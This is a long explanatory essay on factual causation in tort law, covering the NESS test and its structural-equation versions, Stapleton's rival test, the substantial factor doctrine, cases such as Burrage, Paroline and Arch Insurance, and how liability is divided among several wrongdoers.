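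This answers Fischer's claim that only policy or intuition could separate the cases, because the order of steps is a fact about cars. It also fits several other decisions. In one, a hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died had never looked for one. In another, a driver failed to signal before turning, but the oncoming driver was not looking. However, Wright has added a rule to the basic test. A court can ignore the order of steps when it explains why a car stopped, but not when it explains why a car failed to stop. Nor is it obvious why a missing first step should excuse a missing second step when neither had any effect. Fischer seems right that the basic test does not decide the case.

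The answer matters because similar cases are common in product liability. A manufacturer leaves a vital instruction off a label, the user never reads the label, and a bystander is hurt. If reading comes first in the process, the manufacturer's omission is not a cause, however careless it was. The bystander can then sue only the user, who may have no money.

Fumerton and Kress raise a broader worry about omissions. If trains collide because a railway worker failed to pull a switch, they also collide because Bill Gates was not there to supervise the worker, and because nobody had invented a device to warn the drivers. All these absences pass the NESS test. This result is odd but fairly harmless, since a court considers only wrongful conduct, and limits on the scope of liability narrow the list further.

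### The test written as equations

Computer scientists have tried to make the test precise enough to calculate. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, restates the test in terms of a set of events that all occurred, and criticizes it for leaving "sufficient" undefined despite looking formal.

In the poison case, Wright adds the condition that the victim was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the shorter set, in which somebody poisoned the tea and the victim drank it, is just as sufficient for death, because the victim dies whether the poison takes effect or something else kills them first. If the set does need more conditions, it is unclear where to stop. It might also have to include the victim's lack of immunity, or the fact that nobody gave an antidote within five minutes.

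Halpern's remedy is to use *structural equations*. A modeller lists the relevant variables and their possible values, then writes an equation showing how each variable depends on the others. The equations run in one direction. If either lightning or a dropped match will start a forest fire, setting the match variable to "dropped" produces a fire, but setting the fire variable to "burning" does not change the match variable. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, used these equations to define sufficiency. The resulting version of the NESS test agreed with a definition of causation by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl on every example in their paper.

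Beckers criticises that version for missing some obvious causes, and offers one closer to Wright's wording. In this version, *C* is a *direct NESS cause* of *E* if there is a group of other facts, *W*, that meets three conditions:

1. *C*, *E* and everything in *W* are true.
2. *C* and *W* together guarantee *E* under *E*'s own equation, whatever values the other variables take.
3. *W* alone does not guarantee *E*.

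*W* can be empty. A NESS cause is anything that a chain of direct NESS causes connects to the result.

Beckers applies this to Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. The equations have the same structure as those for the poison and the axe. That case needs four variables, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. The variable "Course" is 1 if the poison runs its full course in a living body.

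- Course = Poison **and not** Axe
- Death = Axe **or** Course

| Variable | What happened | If the attacker had stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| Poison | 1 | 1 |
| Axe | 1 | 0 |
| Course | 0 | 1 |
| Death | 1 | 1 |

In the actual case, the axe is a direct cause. Axe = 1 guarantees death under the second equation, whatever the value of Course, and the empty set does not guarantee it. The poison does not appear in the second equation, so it could cause death only through Course. But the poison did not run its course, and Course = 0 does nothing to bring about death. There is no chain from the poison to the death, so the poison is not a cause.

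The model also provides an answer to Halpern's argument that the poison was sufficient. If Poison = 1, the equations together guarantee death, with or without the axe, so the poison is lawfully sufficient. Beckers instead requires a chain in which each fact meets the conditions of the next equation, and the poison has no such chain. This is a clear version of the distinction that Fumerton and Kress asked Wright to draw.

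However, following chains produces a strange result in the last column. If the attacker had stayed away, the absence of the axe would have allowed the poison to run its course and kill the victim. The attacker's absence would therefore be a NESS cause of death by poison. Beckers calls the matching result about Suzy unacceptable and adds a *counterfactual* condition, one about what would have happened otherwise.

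An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required that the alternative to a cause would not also have been a NESS cause of the result. This was too strict because it excluded the axe as a cause, since the axe's absence would have led to death through the poison. Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition compares the routes to the result. *C* is a cause if it leads to the result along some route, and an alternative to *C* would not have led to the result along that route or any part of it.

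The axe led directly to death, whereas without it death would have come only through Course. Because the routes differ, the axe is a cause. When the attacker stays away, the absence of the axe leads to death through Course, whereas a blow would have killed directly. Beckers counts a direct link as part of every route, so the attacker's absence is not a cause. According to Beckers, Wright rejects any such counterfactual requirement. But the test needs some addition if it is to follow causal chains without counting everyone who failed to interrupt them as a cause.

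### What the equations leave to the modeller

Structural equations make the calculation precise, but someone still has to choose the equations. The simplest equation for the brakes is that the car stops if the driver presses the pedal and the company has repaired the brakes. Neither happened, and either failure alone guarantees that the car will not stop, so both failures are causes under Beckers's definition, as with the two switches.

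A modeller can obtain Wright's answer by adding a variable for the brakes failing when the driver presses the pedal. The car then fails to stop if the driver does not press the pedal or if the brakes fail when he does. Since he never pressed it, the brakes never failed in this way, and only his omission is a cause. Fischer's reversed answer comes from using a variable for the driver leaving working brakes unused. The car then fails to stop if the company does not repair the brakes or if the driver leaves working brakes unused, and only the company's omission is a cause. The car stops under the same conditions in all three models. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to prefer one, and the choice depends on how the modeller thinks braking works.

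Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable can take. In another of Halpern's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to do the damage. If the first defendant has only an on-off switch, the possible values are 0 and 15, and the second defendant is not a cause. If the first can release any whole number of units, the model includes the case where it releases 4. The second defendant's 13 units make the difference in that case, so they count as a cause. Wright's "at least" description of the first discharge avoids this dependence on the first defendant's controls.

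Fixing the variables in advance does help with a technical puzzle from Fumerton and Kress. Suppose some set of conditions, *N*, is enough to start a fire in a basement, and the owner is wearing a blue shirt. Then the statement "either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt, or *N*" is true. That statement alone does not guarantee a fire, but adding the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt does, because it leaves only *N*, so the shirt becomes a necessary member of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress would exclude combined statements that contain a sufficient condition. Halpern's suggestion of allowing only simple facts, each giving one variable a value, also rules out such statements.

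Halpern denies that it is circular to define causation with a causal model. The model's equations describe what would happen if a variable were changed, and the definition uses them to identify what caused a particular event. Halpern also sees an advantage in turning disputes about causation into disputes about which model best describes the world. This is useful when the parties can test the model, but it helps less in the brakes case, where they can agree on every physical fact and still disagree about which variables to use.

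### Stapleton's rival test

Stapleton's "targeted but-for" test avoids causal laws. The court removes other factors one at a time until the defendant's conduct makes a difference. In the 2001 version that Wright quotes, Stapleton compares the removals to a series of experiments.

This test has several advantages. Judges and jurors already know how to ask whether something made a difference, and the plaintiff does not have to describe a complete causal law. In the radioactive bomb case, the court does not have to decide whether anything guaranteed the decay. It imagines the neighbour's bomb removed, and planting the first bomb then makes the difference between a ruined house and an intact one. In the brakes case, the company's failure to repair the brakes would have made the difference if the driver had pressed them, and the driver's failure to press them would have made the difference if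 the company had repaired them. The test therefore consistently treats both failures as causes, and the court can argue openly about which party should be responsible.

Preemption is the main difficulty. The test counts the poison as a cause for the same reason it counts the fire that arrives an hour late. Wright points out that specifying the time of death does not help if the poison would have killed at the same moment as the other cause.

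Stapleton would forbid the court from removing a factor that completely preempted the effect of the defendant's conduct. In Stapleton's example, one person puts a bomb under a car and someone else replaces it with another. The court must leave the replacement in place, so the first bomb makes no difference. The same rule keeps the axe in place and so excludes the poison. Wright objects that the court could apply the rule only if it already knew that the axe preempted the poison, which the test was supposed to establish.

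Both tests rely on causal knowledge, but Wright's uses it more usefully, because it turns on a fact that a pathologist can report, namely whether the poison spent an hour in a living body. Stapleton's depends on whether the axe "completely preempted" the poison, which is the conclusion a court would draw from that evidence. Stapleton could use Wright's question to decide when the restriction applies, but would then be relying on the NESS test for the difficult part of the analysis. Wright reports that Stapleton came to describe the NESS test as the correct approach to the factual question, and the targeted test as building on it.

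Stapleton also suggested that the enemy who poisoned the keg could be responsible because the poison had already doomed the traveller. Wright answers that reducing someone's life expectancy to almost nothing is not the same as causing their death. The law could compensate for the lost expectancy, but it generally does not. The main exception is medical malpractice, where many courts compensate for a lost chance of survival, but only if the patient has died and the negligence might have contributed to the death.

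### Which disputes change a verdict

The circularity charge rarely changes who is liable. Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright's test does not explain why the poisoner did not kill the victim or why the second bridge did not delay the ship, but they do not dispute either result. Beckers's counterfactual condition is also unlikely to matter in court, because an attacker who stays at home has not breached any duty. The blue shirt example is a problem only for defining causation.

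The dispute about omissions changes verdicts. If both failures count as causes, the pedestrian can sue the rental company as well as the driver, and the bystander can sue the manufacturer that left out the instruction. If Wright's view of causal priority is correct, both claims fail on factual causation. The disagreement about contributions of different sizes can also decide whether the smaller polluter is liable at all. In preemption cases, Stapleton's test changes the verdict only if its restriction is dropped, because it would then count the poisoner as a cause of a death by axe.

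## What courts do when several causes were each enough

Courts were deciding cases like the merged campfires decades before anyone wrote down the NESS test. They generally held every contributor liable, as the test would. But American judges explained this result with a loose phrase, "substantial factor", and lawyers then began using it in ordinary accident cases, where the but-for test works well.

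### A bolting horse and two railway fires

In *Corey v. Havener* (1902), the wagon driver sued both of the motorcyclists who had frightened the horse. The riders had not planned anything together, and nobody could tell how much of the injury each had caused. The Massachusetts court thought neither point mattered. If both riders had contributed, each was liable for the whole injury, and the jury had to decide whether they had.

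In *Anderson* (1920), as Kohn recounts in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which joined another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. An earlier Wisconsin decision had excused a railway in that position, but the Minnesota court refused to follow it. If two railways' fires had merged, both would have been liable, and the court did not think one should escape liability merely because nobody knew who had started the other fire. The trial judge had told the jurors to ask whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, and the court upheld their verdict.

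The Wisconsin court narrowed its own rule in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927). One of the railway's locomotives had started one fire, and the origin of the other was unknown. The fires met about 940 feet from the plaintiff's property and destroyed it, though either would have done so alone. The court made the railway pay for all the damage. It would have excused the railway if the other fire had come from a natural cause such as lightning, or had been so much larger that it engulfed the railway's fire. The railway had to prove one of these exceptions and could not.

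Lawyers usually cite these cases for the rule that a cause counts if it was sufficient by itself. But as Wright points out, the plaintiffs in *Corey* and *Anderson* proved only that each defendant contributed to the harm, so the two decisions support a broader rule, under which a plaintiff can recover even without showing that any one of the causes would have been enough.

*Kingston*'s exception for lightning is harder to classify. Wright and Puppe treat a similar rule as a limit on responsibility. On their account, a defendant may avoid liability for harm that would almost certainly have happened anyway through conditions nobody was responsible for. The railway's fire would still be a cause of the loss, but the railway might not have to pay for it.

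The American Law Institute later debated whether to bar recovery whenever the second cause was innocent. Kohn argues against the bar using the example of a nursing home resident who dies of COVID-19. The resident was exposed at the same time by staff whom the home had carelessly left without protective equipment and by another resident who could not understand the danger because of a brain injury. Under the proposed bar, the home could escape liability because the other resident's innocent exposure was also enough to cause the death. Supporters of the bar can answer that the victim would have died even in a carefully run home. Both sides can accept that the staff were a cause, so the dispute is about who should bear the loss. The Restatement now has a separate rule on damages for such cases.

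### How "substantial factor" spread

Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, traces the phrase "substantial factor" to a *Harvard Law Review* article that Jeremiah Smith published in 1911–12. Smith objected to the rule that wrongdoers were not liable for improbable consequences, and proposed asking instead whether the wrong had been a substantial factor in the damage. He meant this as a test for the scope of liability and was content with the but-for test for factual cause.

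The first two Restatements then used the phrase "substantial factor" for both. A negligent defendant was liable only if the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. To be a substantial factor, it also had to be a but-for cause, except where two forces were each enough to do the damage, like the merged fires. Courts increasingly overlooked this limit and used "substantial factor" in place of the but-for test whenever a case involved several possible causes. Since almost every accident has several causes, the exception could have become the general rule.

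In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided that the phrase "substantial factor" could mislead jurors. It could be too strict because the state's model instruction required a substantial factor to be a "material and important ingredient" in the harm, and a small but necessary cause might not seem important enough. It could also be too lenient, because jurors who thought the nurse practitioner's failure to diagnose the blood clots was a serious mistake might call it a substantial factor without asking whether a correct diagnosis would have saved the patient.

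Two of the five judges wanted to keep the phrase. In a concurrence, Justice Lowy argued that it had worked for decades and, outside cases like the two fires, led to the same result as the but-for test. It is hard to imagine a cause contributing substantially to something that would have happened without it. Lowy also feared that the change would hurt plaintiffs with good claims. The majority responded that jurors should be told explicitly that a harm can have more than one but-for cause. That seems the better solution, because if the two tests almost always agree, jurors may as well be given the one that makes clear what they have to decide.

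### What the Third Restatement put in its place

The Third Restatement dropped the "substantial factor" test and split what it had covered among three sections. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule. Section 27 covers overdetermination. It counts each of several acts as a factual cause if that act "alone would have been a factual cause" of the harm at the same time without the others. Each camper's act is therefore a factual cause of the loss of the lodge. The words "at the same time" exclude a fire that arrives an hour late.

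Under section 36, when a defendant's negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes under section 27, the harm is outside the scope of the defendant's liability. This removes the drawback of Wright's "at least" descriptions, which count even a bucketful of waste as a cause beside a large mill's discharge. The bucketful is still a factual cause, but the person who dumped it is not liable. The section applies only when the harm was overdetermined, so it does not protect a person who drops a single match in a dry forest if there would have been no fire without the match.

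The text of section 27 requires each act to have been enough alone, but official comment f goes further. Justice Kennedy describes its example in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Three people lean on a car at the same time, and it rolls off a cliff. No one pushed hard enough to move it alone, but any two together did. As with the votes of the three company directors, no single push was necessary or sufficient. Comment f still treats all three as causes, as the NESS test does, because each push belonged to a group that was enough.

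The gap matters because a court can adopt the text and pay little attention to the comments. It could then hold both campers liable but excuse the three directors who voted to keep selling a dangerous product. The omission is even stranger because the text of section 36 refers to a "causal set", an idea that section 27 covers only in its comments.

Weigand thinks the mistake is in the comments, because holding people liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient weakens the link between a defendant and the harm too much. For unusual cases, Weigand would rely on older doctrines about people who act together. Robertson describes how these work when eight boys join in a dangerous rock-throwing game and a rock hits somebody, but nobody knows who threw it. Each boy either threw the rock or encouraged the one who did, so the court can treat all eight as responsible.

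That approach works for three directors at a meeting, but it fit the 26 mill owners in *Warren v. Parkhurst* poorly because they had no agreement to pollute the creek. The court still inferred a common design because each owner knew what the others were doing. Under Comment f, the result is the same without an invented agreement. Section 36 would not relieve the owners of liability, because it is meant for a contribution that "pales by comparison" with the others, and no discharge does if all 26 are small.

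### Causal sets in two courts

The Massachusetts court adopted only part of the Restatement's approach in *Doull*. In the rare case of several sufficient causes, the judge now gives jurors the example of the two campfires and explains that a defendant whose conduct was "fully capable" of causing the harm should not escape liability merely because another sufficient cause was operating at the same time. A model instruction on *Premises Liability* (2024) gives judges three versions: one for a single cause, one for multiple causes, and a supplement for simultaneous sufficient causes.

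In a footnote, the court called causal sets a novel idea that judges could use if they found it helpful. It said causal sets did not change the standard, because a defendant would still have to be a but-for cause. This misreads comment f, which was written to cover people who were not but-for causes. If a trial judge follows the new instruction literally, the three people who pushed the car all escape liability. The court also kept the old "substantial factor" instruction for asbestos and other toxic substances until it could hear full argument about them.

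The federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit had already given causal sets a larger role in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009). Residents of Uravan, a uranium-milling town in Colorado, blamed their illnesses on radiation. The court held that a plaintiff must prove either that the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause of the injury, or that it was a necessary part of a set of causes that would probably have produced the injury without any causes outside the set. The second option is very close to the NESS test.

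The residents lost anyway. Their experts called radiation a substantial factor in the illnesses but did not show that it met either requirement. This counts against Weigand's fear that causal sets will let plaintiffs win without proving causation. A plaintiff still has to identify a set of causes that was enough to produce the harm and show why it would not have been enough without the defendant's contribution, which is more than the phrase "substantial factor" requires.

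*June* had little influence on *Doull*, although both opinions cite it. The majority used it to show that an injury can have many causes, and Lowy used it to show that the last two Restatements require essentially the same thing. The majority counted more than two-thirds of American jurisdictions as requiring but-for causation in most cases. It named only Iowa's court, in the trampoline case, as having replaced "substantial factor" with the Third Restatement's approach.

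### Burrage and the ordinary meaning of "results from"

The United States Supreme Court has been stricter when a statute uses causal words. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a long-time drug user died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold. Federal law imposed a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the use of the drug. The medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they could not say that the user would have lived without it.

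The Court held that this was not enough. It reasoned that, in ordinary English, one thing results from another only if it would not have happened without the other. The heroin did not have to be the only cause. It would have been a but-for cause if adding it had turned a survivable mixture into a deadly one. The Court left open what should happen if the heroin had been deadly by itself, but its rule does exclude a dose that was neither necessary nor sufficient. If three dealers had each sold one of three equal doses, any two of which would kill, none of the sales would meet the test.

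*Burrage* is part of a wider trend. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, argues that the Court has created a rule of interpretation under which any causal language in a statute means but-for cause. Sperino finds that the rule did not exist until 2013 and was not certain until 2020, although the Court presents it as an ancient principle of the common law. Sperino also finds that the Court's own decisions from the previous forty years contradict that claim.

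*Ordinary Causation* (Macleod 2019) tested the claim about ordinary English by surveying a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people who were eligible to serve on juries. According to Marcia McCormick's review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, each participant read a short story modelled on a case in which the Court had required but-for causation. In one story, an employer had two reasons for dismissing a worker, one of which was the worker's age, and participants had to say whether the employer had dismissed the worker "because of" age.

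Macleod wrote four versions of each story and randomly assigned participants to them. The improper reason was either necessary and sufficient for the result, necessary but not sufficient, sufficient but not necessary, or neither. A sizeable majority of participants called it a cause when it was not necessary, and even when it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Sufficiency affected the answers much more than necessity did. Small changes in the causal wording also changed the answers, so participants were not simply blaming anyone who had behaved badly.

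These results are strong evidence against the Court's account of ordinary English. They fit the NESS test better than the but-for test, though they do not show that people think in terms of sufficient sets. McCormick reports that most participants seemed to read the statutory words as meaning "substantial factor". Participants in the minority were just as confident as the majority that theirs was the only correct reading. Judges therefore have good reason not to rely on their own sense of what a word obviously means.

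### One offender among thousands

In *Paroline*, three months after *Burrage*, the Supreme Court had to decide how much one person should pay for harm that thousands had caused. The victim, whom the courts called Amy, had been sexually abused as a child by an uncle who made images of the abuse. She seemed to recover after therapy, but at 17 she learned that people were trading the images on the internet, and knowing that strangers kept looking at them did her lasting damage. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 illegal images, two of which showed her.

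A federal statute required offenders to pay victims restitution for their full losses. Amy asked Paroline for nearly $3.4 million: almost $3 million for lost income and about $500,000 for treatment. Both sides agreed that she had not known who Paroline was. The trial judge awarded nothing, because the government could not show which losses Amy would have avoided without Paroline's offence. The appeals court held that every possessor was liable for her entire loss.

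The Supreme Court rejected both results. Kennedy, writing for five justices, first read the statute as covering only losses within the scope of liability (in the older term, losses proximately caused by the offence). Her lost income and the cost of her treatment met that requirement because they were direct and foreseeable results of such offences. The difficulty was factual cause. Thousands of people would have viewed the images without Paroline, so his offence was not a but-for cause, and it was clearly not enough to cause the whole loss either.

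Amy and the government relied on comment f and similar rules in tort law. Amy argued that each possessor belonged to a group whose conduct was enough to cause her distress, so each was a cause of all of it. She was in effect applying the NESS test and then treating every NESS cause as fully liable. Kennedy called such rules "a kind of legal fiction", since conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient could not strictly be a cause. But he thought the principles behind them were sound. Without them, a person hurt by many wrongdoers could be left with no remedy, even though a person hurt by one would have a good claim.

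Kennedy would not extend the fiction to make Paroline pay the full $3.4 million. Paroline's part was very small, he had no contact with most of the other offenders, and he had no clear way to recover their shares from them. Making one possessor pay for what thousands did might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Court instead told judges to set an amount that fits the offender's "relative role in the causal process", which for someone like Paroline should be neither severe nor merely symbolic.

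A judge might start with the victim's total loss from the continuing trade in the images, leaving out remote losses such as the cost of a car accident on the way to therapy. The judge would then consider:

- how many offenders courts had already found to have contributed to the loss;
- how many more the authorities were likely to catch and convict;
- any reliable estimate of the total number of offenders, including those never caught;
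- whether the defendant had copied or distributed the images;
- whether the defendant had any connection with their production;
- how many images of the victim the defendant had.

The Court did not say how much weight to give each factor, and warned against turning them into a rigid formula. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two other justices, thought that this left judges to pick a number. Trial courts that had awarded Amy less than her full loss had ordered between $50 and $530,000. Roberts also argued that only the total number of offenders could measure one person's relative part. Amy's lawyers had estimated that Paroline's share on that basis was one in 71,000, or about $47. Roberts thought that the statute allowed no recovery, and that the Court should have said so and let Congress fix it.

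Justice Sotomayor also dissented, but for the opposite reason. She argued that Congress had ordered restitution of the full amount, and that established tort principles made each offender liable for the whole of an indivisible injury. She thought it perverse for a victim to recover nothing because too many people had harmed her. If full liability was too harsh on a particular defendant, the judge could order payment in instalments.

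Roberts's criticism of the arithmetic is hard to answer. The number of convicted offenders shows how many people are available to pay, but not how much any of them contributed to the harm. Including it makes more sense as a way of getting the victim paid, though even then payment would be slow. Most of the offenders whom courts had ordered to pay Amy owed $5,000 or less, and at $5,000 each it would take 680 of them to cover $3.4 million.

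Congress responded with the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*. It endorsed an "aggregate causation standard", under which every offender who contributes to the harm owes compensation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the Act kept the Court's "relative role" approach but added a $3,000 minimum payment and a fund to compensate victims. The Congressional Record (2018) describes $3,000 as the least consistent with an offender's relative role. This minimum is more than sixty times the $47 an equal division would have produced, so the causal estimate cannot be its only basis. Congress in effect chose an amount large enough to matter to both the offender and the victim.

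### The British insurance case

The UK Supreme Court faced the same problem of numbers in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). Some businesses had insurance against losses from an outbreak of disease within 25 miles of their premises. When the government closed businesses because of COVID-19, the insurers refused to pay. They argued that the government was responding to the national epidemic and would have ordered the closures even without any cases within 25 miles of the policyholder. No single local outbreak was therefore necessary for the closures, just as no single camper's fire was necessary for the loss of the lodge.

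The court rejected this argument. It compared the cases of disease to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it still seems right to call each push a cause. Likewise, every case of COVID-19 that existed when the government acted was an equally effective cause of the closures. A business had to show only that there had been at least one case within the area its policy covered.

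The bus and the Restatement's car are almost the same example, but the two courts drew different conclusions from them. Kennedy called it a fiction to treat such a contribution as a cause. The British judges thought the idea of causation did not rule out treating it as one, and the NESS test supports them, because any given person can be placed in a group of 14 that would not have been enough without that person. However, *Arch* was about what insurers had promised to cover. Each insurer pays under its own contract, so the court did not have to decide whether one small contributor should pay for damage that thousands had done together. *Arch* therefore gives much less guidance for a tort claim, where that question can determine whether a defendant owes $47 or $3.4 million.

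### When nobody knows who did it

Some cases look like overdetermination but are problems of missing evidence about which act caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. If a witness had seen the pellet's path, the but-for test would have identified one hunter as the cause and cleared the other. In the lodge case, more evidence would not help, because everyone already knows what both fires did.

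The court in *Summers* shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, so each was liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. The American Law Institute put this rule in section 28 of the Third Restatement. The plaintiff must sue everyone whose wrongful conduct created the risk and prove that at least one of them caused the harm. If the plaintiff cannot reasonably prove which one did, the defendants must prove that they did not.

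Shifting the burden of proof would not help the lodge owner, because each camper could easily meet it under the but-for test by pointing to the other's fire. Applying the rule for sufficient causes to *Summers* would also be wrong, because it would count a hunter as a cause even if his shot had missed. Kohn makes a similar distinction about someone who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected co-workers. If both exposures were sufficient and simultaneous, the victim needs the rule from *Anderson*. The rule from *Summers* applies when only one defendant can have been the cause.

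Holding each defendant liable for the whole loss is harder to justify when there are many possible defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not discover which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a share of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the DES her mother took. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million judgment.

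A company that pays on this basis may have had no connection to the particular plaintiff. The justification is that over many similar cases, each company pays for roughly as much harm as its product caused. New York's highest court took this reasoning further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). Wright and Puppe note that it held companies that had sold the drug for use in pregnancy liable even if they proved they had not supplied the plaintiff's mother, because exempting them would upset the overall proportions. Market-share liability has not spread far beyond this drug, and Robertson omits it from a list of exceptions to the usual rules because of its declining significance.

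The evidence may also leave unclear whether a substance caused the plaintiff's illness at all. Suppose that a disease affects 10 in every 1,000 people who were not exposed to a chemical, and 25 in every 1,000 who were. About 15 of those 25 would not otherwise have become ill. If nothing else distinguishes the plaintiff from the other exposed people who became ill, there is a 60% chance that the chemical caused the plaintiff's illness. According to the Institute, courts have generally let a jury find causation when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, because the chemical is then more likely than not to be the cause. But no one can tell from these figures which of the 25 people the chemical made ill.

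Asbestos claims often combine missing evidence with possible overdetermination. If a worker inhaled fibres at ten workplaces, doctors often cannot tell whether one exposure caused the disease, whether all ten were needed, or whether any six would have been enough. If one exposure caused it, the worker needs a rule like the one in *Summers*. If all ten were needed, the but-for test works. If any six would have been enough, the worker can hold all the employers liable only under a rule like comment f. When doctors cannot tell which of these happened, the worker cannot show which rule the court should apply.

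## Who must pay: joint, several and mixed liability

The NESS test determines only whether each defendant was a cause of a loss, so it tells a court who may have to pay but not how much. Each of the 26 mill owners was a cause of the ruined land, but it does not follow that each owed a twenty-sixth of the land's value, or that each owed all of it. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, therefore separates causation, legal responsibility and ultimate liability.

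### One loss of $100

Suppose the lodge was worth $100, the two campers were equally responsible, and the owner did nothing wrong. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can collect the full $100 from either camper, or some from each, but no more than $100 in total. If A pays it all, A can recover $50 from B through a claim for *contribution*. Under *several liability*, each camper owes the owner only $50. If both campers can pay, each ends up paying $50 under either rule.

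Suppose B is bankrupt and has no assets. Under joint and several liability, A pays $100, and A's contribution claim against B is worthless. Under several liability, A pays $50 and the owner does not recover the other $50. The choice of rule therefore mainly determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay or cannot be found.

*Reallocation* divides the share of a party who cannot pay among the remaining parties in proportion to their responsibility. If the owner is blameless, only A remains, so A pays $100, as under joint and several liability. The two rules give different results when the owner is partly at fault. Suppose the owner had stacked dry brush against the walls, and a jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to the owner and 40% to each camper. If B cannot pay, A pays $80 under joint and several liability. Under several liability, A pays $40 and the owner bears $60. Reallocation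 splits B's $40 two to one between A and the owner, because A's responsibility is twice the owner's, so A pays about $67 and the owner bears about $33.

The word "several" is confusing partly because its meaning has changed. According to a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), the word once meant that a defendant was liable as though its own negligence had caused all the harm. It came to mean liability for a fractional share only after states began passing "tort reform" statutes to limit liability.

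Contribution is not always as simple as it is between the campers. In Alabama, a wrongdoer who has paid the whole loss generally cannot recover anything from the others. In most states, a defendant who settles with the victim cannot claim contribution from another wrongdoer unless the settlement also ends that wrongdoer's liability. The time limit for claiming contribution usually runs from the payment rather than the accident, so B may face a claim from A after the owner has run out of time to sue B. Contribution also differs from *indemnity*, which shifts the entire loss to someone else, as when a manufacturer has to reimburse an innocent shop that sold its defective product.

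### Fifty states and five tracks

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states with pure joint and several liability, 14 with pure several liability, and 29 with some mixture. If the lodge were in Alabama, A would also pay the bankrupt B's share, but across the border in Georgia A would pay only $50.

The labels are rough. The survey lists Florida as a pure several liability state, but the law firm White and Williams notes that Florida keeps joint and several liability for intentional acts and for economic damage from pollution. States in the mixed group vary even more. In Texas, joint and several liability does not apply to defendants who are less than 51% at fault, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a summary by the American Tort Reform Association, a business lobby group. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for financial losses such as medical bills,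 but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

The American Law Institute's volume on *Apportionment of Liability* sets out five alternative "tracks" without choosing among them. The table below applies each track to a $100 injury, made up of $60 in financial losses and $40 for pain and suffering. The victim is blameless, A and B are equally responsible, and B is bankrupt.

| Track | Rule | A pays | Victim goes without |
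|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joint and several liability | $100 | $0 |
| B | Several liability | $50 | $50 |
| C | Joint and several liability with reallocation | $100 | $0 |
| D | Joint and several liability only for defendants whose responsibility reaches a threshold | $100 if the threshold is 50% or lower, otherwise $50 | $0 or $50 |
| E | Joint and several liability for financial losses, several liability for the rest | $80 | $20 |

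Track D protects minor wrongdoers, but with a threshold of 51%, a jury that raises A's share from 50% to 51% doubles A's bill from $50 to $100. No jury can measure responsibility that finely. A threshold also works badly when a harm has many small contributors. If the 26 mill owners were equally responsible, each would have a share of just under 4%, far below a threshold like the one in Texas. If ten of them were bankrupt, the landowner would lose 38% of the damages even though the other 16 could pay.

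(The methods for setting the percentages are a separate subject. All five tracks take them as given.)

### Deliberate wrongdoers and the people who should have stopped them

Section 12 of the Apportionment volume overrides the tracks for anyone who commits a tort that requires intent, such as battery. That person is jointly and severally liable for any indivisible injury the tort causes, even in a state where careless defendants owe only their own shares. Someone who meant to do harm has little ground to complain about also having to pay a careless person's share. But the rule often does little for victims in practice, because many violent criminals have no money and the police never find some of them.

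Section 14 matters more to victims. Suppose a hotel in an area with frequent break-ins leaves a room's lock broken, and an intruder attacks the guest. A jury might assign 90% of the responsibility to the intruder and 10% to the hotel. If the intruder has no money, under several liability the guest recovers only $10 of every $100 in damages. Section 14 makes the hotel liable for the intruder's $90 as well as its own $10, and the hotel can then seek contribution from the intruder.

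This is because hotels' duty to fit working locks exists to keep out intruders. A jury will nearly always think an intruder far worse than a careless hotel, so under several liability a hotel would pay less for making a more vicious attack possible.

The rule has two limits. First, the defendant must have failed to protect the victim from the *specific* risk of a deliberate wrong. Slightly increasing danger in general is not enough. Second, the defendant takes on only the deliberate wrongdoer's share. If another company's ordinary carelessness had contributed 20% to the guest's injury, section 14 would not make the hotel cover that 20%.

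### How far back responsibility reaches

Section 14 applies only if the hotel is liable, which it might not have been two centuries ago. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) traces the old "last wrongdoer" rule to the English case of *Vicars v. Wilcocks* (1806). The defendant had falsely accused a worker of misconduct, and the employer wrongly dismissed the worker after hearing the accusation. The court held that the accuser was not liable. Lawyers took the case to mean that only the last person to do wrong had to pay, which kept lawsuits simple.

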